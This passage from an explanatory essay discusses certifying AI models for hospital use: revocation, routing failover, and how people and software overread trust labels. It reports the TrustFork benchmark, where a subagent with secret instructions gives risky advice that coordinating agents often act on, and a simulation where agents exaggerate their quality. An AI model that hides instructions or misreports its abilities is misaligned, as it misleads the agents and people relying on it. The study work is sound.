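- Each service truthfully reports what it accepted and when.
- The records survive crashes, and nobody can forge the signatures.

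The first two conditions will be hard to meet when agents use other companies' tools. A single outside service that offers no fence and no way to check its pending work can keep the verdict at "indeterminate" permanently. The verdict also does not undo actions already taken. If the scheduler has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not booked a new one, the hospital has to fix that separately.

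Copied credentials also need short lifetimes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that a credential that a gate checks offline is extremely hard or impossible to revoke, and suggests credentials that last about five minutes. Replacing a credential may only pause the work that depends on it. In *Nexus* (2026), none of six queued commands ran on a phone after the server replaced its credential, but they stayed in the queue and could run once someone paired the phone again. A hospital would have to delete such commands to cancel them.

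### When every router switches at once

Revoking a popular model's certificate could cause an outage elsewhere. Suppose model A handles 50,000 requests an hour, model B 30,000 and model C 20,000, and B and C could each take on 25 percent more work. Together, B and C could handle another 12,500 requests an hour. If every router drops model A at once, the other 37,500 requests an hour will fail. Automatic retries would add to the load and could slow B and C for their existing customers.

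Faster revocation worsens the surge of traffic to other suppliers. If gates check a shared list every minute, nearly all of model A's traffic moves within a minute. If each customer's certificate expires at a different time over six days, the other suppliers have time to add servers, but the faulty model stays in use longer.

Websites recover from revocation more easily than AI models do. The CA/Browser Forum reasons that owners should be able to replace any certificate within 24 hours, and changing a site's key leaves the rest of the site the same. DigiCert, another issuer, notes that the usual deadlines apply even when many certificates need revoking together. To fix a harmful tendency, a developer may have to retrain the model, because a new key would not change its behavior. The laboratory then has to test the model again, so an issuer that followed the web's deadlines could leave customers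 without a certified replacement for weeks.

The issuer could withdraw permission in stages. It might end model A's use for drug orders immediately and for patient summaries the next day, but allow it to write appointment letters until the other suppliers have more capacity. If someone steals a key, the issuer should revoke all permissions at once, because an attacker could use the key for any task.

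Hospitals can prepare for a revocation by reserving capacity on a second certified model and practising the switch. The second model should come from a different developer and have different underlying weights, since two products built on the same model could lose their certificates on the same day. Hospitals should also test any newly published jailbreak on the second model before sending it more work, because some jailbreaks work on several developers' models.

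## How people and software read more into a certificate than it says

Even an accurate certificate that nobody has reason to revoke can lead to harm if a reader assumes it covers something the issuer never tested.

### From a test report to a green label

Suppose the laboratory in the hospital example tested model A only on the English-language records of adult outpatients. The table follows its result from the report to a hospital ward. (The details are invented.)

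| Stage | What the reader sees | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's report | 94% of 500 summaries had no important error. All the records were in English and came from adult outpatients. The test did not cover children or drug doses. | Nothing |
| Certificate | Model's hash, expiry date and a score of 94 | The patients, the language and the exclusions |
| Gateway's decision | Pass | The score, including the 6% of summaries with an important error |
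| Staff dashboard | A green "certified" label | The task and the threshold |
| Children's ward | Permission to calculate a child's drug dose | Any connection to the test |

The laboratory leaves out the conditions at the second stage because the machine-readable certificate has no fields for them. A nurse who sees the green label can still ask for the report, but the gateway can only apply its rule to the fields it receives, so it treats a child's record and an adult's record the same way.

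A link to the report does not solve this. AgentDID's sample credential includes one, but a router that compares a score with a threshold never opens it. Saparning's certificate omits different information, as it includes the permitted scope but not the scores.

A single score can also hide a known problem. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives the example of a clinical tool that splits a recommendation into claims and measures how much evidence supports them. The tool reports 95 percent support, although the drug's official label contradicts the claim that the drug suits a patient with kidney function that poor. A doctor who saw that claim would stop, but the score doesn't show the contradiction because it counts only support.

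### Agents that choose by label

An agent that delegates work often knows little about the other agents except their labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TrustFork to measure how much those labels matter. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a coordinating model can delegate to four subagents. One has secret instructions that make its advice risky, and the other three serve the user. A subagent's label may give its model, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the coordinator's own model family. Some tasks use true labels, while others use false ones or none. The coordinator cannot change files itself, so every change depends on which subagent it authorises.

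The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 agent systems. Each system paired a coordinating model with a harness, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. In the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, the coordinator obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and 74.6 percent with reversed ones. Reversing the labels had less effect on what the systems then did. The risky response governed the action in 18.1 percent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones.

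The labels may not explain the whole difference, because in the paper's worked examples the tasks with altered labels also used a different set of models as subagents.

The coordinator still acted on the risky response in 72.0 percent of the cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged across all 16 systems.

### When the label is genuine

Mao and colleagues also tested whether attesting the subagents' identities would help. Software checked each subagent's provider and model against a trusted list, rejected any mismatch and showed the coordinator the attested identity. The researchers compared this with hiding the labels and with requiring a fresh check of the evidence before every change. The table gives the harm remaining at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

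| Harness | Ordinary labels | Attested identities | Hidden identities | Evidence check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Harm rose under all three harnesses when identities were attested, although the 0.2 rise under OpenClaw is negligible. Mao and colleagues think attestation made the labels more credible. The attestation covered only the provider and model, so a subagent with secret instructions could pass it without misreporting either.

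This part of the study used only one coordinating model, Minimax-M3, and the other results were mixed. There were 24 scores, covering eight kinds of failure under each of three harnesses. With attestation, 11 improved, 12 got worse and one stayed the same. Under Pi, the coordinator was much better at recognising security risks. Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 scores but slightly raised the final harm under OpenCode and Pi. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

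The experiment suggests that proving one fact about an agent can be harmful if a language model treats the proof as a reason to trust the agent in general. A gate with a fixed rule would not extend trust this way on its own, but the person who writes the rule could make the same mistake. The experiment does not show that safety certificates make agents more dangerous, because the attested identities contained no safety claim.

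A more direct test would give the subagents signed records of safety tests, half of them about the task at hand and half about something unrelated. If the coordinator gave both groups of subagents the same authority, it would be reading too much into the certificates.

### What people thought the padlock meant

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock to show that the connection to a site was encrypted. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, who worked at Google, asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States to judge a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Some people saw a padlock beside the shop's address, others saw a neutral settings icon and others saw no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the neutral icon and 50 percent of those who saw none.

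Everyone then chose the padlock's meaning from a list. Only 11 percent chose just the secure connection. Another 59 percent chose it along with broader meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data, and 30 percent chose only wrong meanings. Among people who had mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it.

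The researchers also showed people Chrome's information panel, which displays a message that the connection is secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose from 17 to 78 percent, though the message gave them no reason to think the shop was honest. A written explanation of an AI certificate could also reassure people without correcting their mistake about what it certifies.

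These answers concern an imaginary purchase, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to the padlock in real browsing. In a field experiment, *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent a fake security alert to 266 university IT staff. Of those who opened it, 72 percent clicked a link that used HTTPS and 60 percent clicked one that did not. The difference could be chance (p = 0.17), and Ma and colleagues call the results merely suggestive. The padlock study cites the higher rate without this caveat.

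Google explained its plan to retire the padlock in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* lists Google's three main reasons: HTTPS had become normal, few people understood the icon, and nearly all phishing sites displayed it.

### What people missed in extended validation

Extended-validation certificates had the opposite problem. A certificate authority issues one after checking which legal entity is behind a site, and browsers used to show that entity's name beside the address. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether users acted on the name. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1 percent of its users and still showed it to a control group of another 1 percent. Each group had millions of people.

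| Behaviour on sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in saved card details that users accepted | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Page visits on which users opened the security panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and accidental clicks on the larger sign may partly explain it. Among the 20 most-visited sites, one had clearly fewer visits when Chrome hid the name.

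Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions of the page gave the wrong country beside the company's name. At most 8 percent of any group mentioned the country, and the error did not make people significantly less comfortable about logging in. A criminal could exploit this. One researcher had already obtained a certificate for a "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company.

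Safari had stopped displaying the company's name by then, and other browsers were making it less prominent. Sectigo, which sells these certificates, objected in its podcast *Root Causes 32* (2019) that university research had found much less crime on sites that had them. Both findings could be true, since the certificates could be a useful signal that people ignored. Software could use such a signal reliably because it checks every field that its rule includes, but the rule would still need to avoid treating a company's legal identity as proof of honesty.

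*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that labels on AI systems increased trust in some studies but not in others, perhaps because they matter most for systems that people find moderately trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing one. However, the Chrome experiment suggests that people may not act on what they call important.

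A label can also suggest qualities that nobody has checked. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how readers judged three specific situations involving cars, but it made readers see the technology as more benevolent.

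### Conditions that a gate must match

The most direct remedy is to put the test's conditions into certificate fields that the gateway must compare with each request. If the laboratory had done this for model A, the gateway would have refused the request from the children's ward.

| Field | Certificate | Request | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a record | Calculate a drug dose | No |
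| Patient's age | 18 or over | 6 | No |
| Language | English | English | Yes |
| Excluded uses | Choosing drugs or doses | Calculate a drug dose | Excluded |

The gateway should admit a request only if it matches every scope field and none of the exclusions. It should also reject a certificate that contains a condition it does not recognise. X.509 issuers can already require this by marking a field as critical, because software must reject a certificate if it does not recognise a critical field.

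The method depends on each request being described accurately. If the ward's software labels everything "summary", the gateway will let a dose calculation through. Even a real request for a summary might end with a question about the dose. Narrow scopes also lead to more refusals, which gives busy staff a reason to choose whichever label gets the request accepted. The hospital would need to check a sample of requests against their labels.

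Some conditions are hard to express in a certificate field. The laboratory can specify adult patients, but it would struggle to define "records as tidy as the ones we tested". It could include a measurable limit, such as a maximum length, and describe the rest in the report for whoever writes the gateway's rule.

### Separate verdicts and the option of none

A certificate can also keep different questions apart instead of giving one trust level. The verdict tiers in AR4SI do this for a machine. Koomullil proposes something similar for each answer a model gives, called the Universal Assurance Card. It has separate fields for matters such as evidence, scope, freshness and safety, and one of four overall verdicts:

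- **Certified:** the answer meets the card's requirements.
- **Partial:** it meets only some of them.
- **Residue:** the system has removed the claims it could not certify and kept the rest.
- **Abstain:** the system does not certify the answer.

A separate policy for each use, like the hospital's different thresholds, then decides whether to accept, reject or downgrade the answer.

Koomullil tested counting contradictions separately from support, using a public set of questions with contradictions added. The method caught every added contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers. A simpler check of textual similarity had to block 26.6 percent of sound answers to catch every contradiction. The result is encouraging, but Koomullil had revised the hypotheses after earlier versions of the test. The card was still only a specification in May 2026.

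An issuer with too little evidence should be able to withhold a verdict. If the laboratory has not tested the system on children's records, the certificate should leave that verdict blank, and a gate for the children's ward should treat the blank as a refusal. A middling score would be worse, because a gate with a low threshold might accept it. Issuers that depend on developers' fees may be reluctant to leave verdicts blank.

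The padlock studies suggest replacing the green label staff see with a warning that appears when someone tries to use a model outside its tested scope. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings over reassuring signs, partly because earlier research had already gotten more people to heed browser warnings. The warning must be rare enough that staff still read it.

### Checks after admission

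A gateway's owner should also keep checking a model after admitting it. The hospital can look for errors and also watch what people ask the model to do. If people start asking about doses as well as requesting summaries, the hospital can step in before anyone comes to depend on the answers.

Timing matters more when agents can act. In TrustFork, some coordinators received contradicting evidence after consulting all four subagents. The risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when they corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5 percent when they did so afterwards. Once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases. Later monitoring can therefore limit repeated mistakes in summaries, but irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

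Requiring such a check did not reliably reduce harm for Minimax-M3, as the earlier table shows. Under OpenClaw, coordinators often did not receive the safer subagents' answers, so there was less evidence to check. The check also increased the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Whether an imperfect certificate beats brand or price

Advocates of licensing can reply that, without certificates, a hospital might pick a famous brand or the cheapest model, and people read too much into brands as well. A certificate that staff sometimes misread could still lead to better choices.

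In a simulation in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), ten agents competed for tasks, and some could exaggerate their own quality. Choosing agents by their own claims gave an average result of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random. Real Claude models also scored lower when chosen by their claims (8.90) than when chosen at random (9.30). Choosing by attested quality came close to the best possible result.

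Prakash's result is a good argument against relying on sellers' own claims, but it compares attested quality with those claims and with chance, not with brand or price. Many real certificates would also be a worse guide than a verified measure of quality, especially if they were based on tests of a different task.

A fairer comparison would use a wide range of hospital tasks, with several candidate models for each, because on a single task any rule could pick a good model by chance. Each of five rules would then pick a model for every task: the highest certified score, the best-known brand, the lowest price, a random draw and a short trial by the hospital itself. Doctors would mark the results without knowing which rule had picked the model.

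Some of the tasks should fall outside the certificates' scope, and the certificate rule should run in two versions, one that ignores scope and one that refuses tasks no certificate covers. If the version that ignores scope still did better on the untested tasks than choosing by brand or price, the advocates would have a strong case for imperfect certificates. If it did worse, hospitals would have reason to insist on the version that refuses, and the comparison would also have to include the cost of leaving those tasks to staff.
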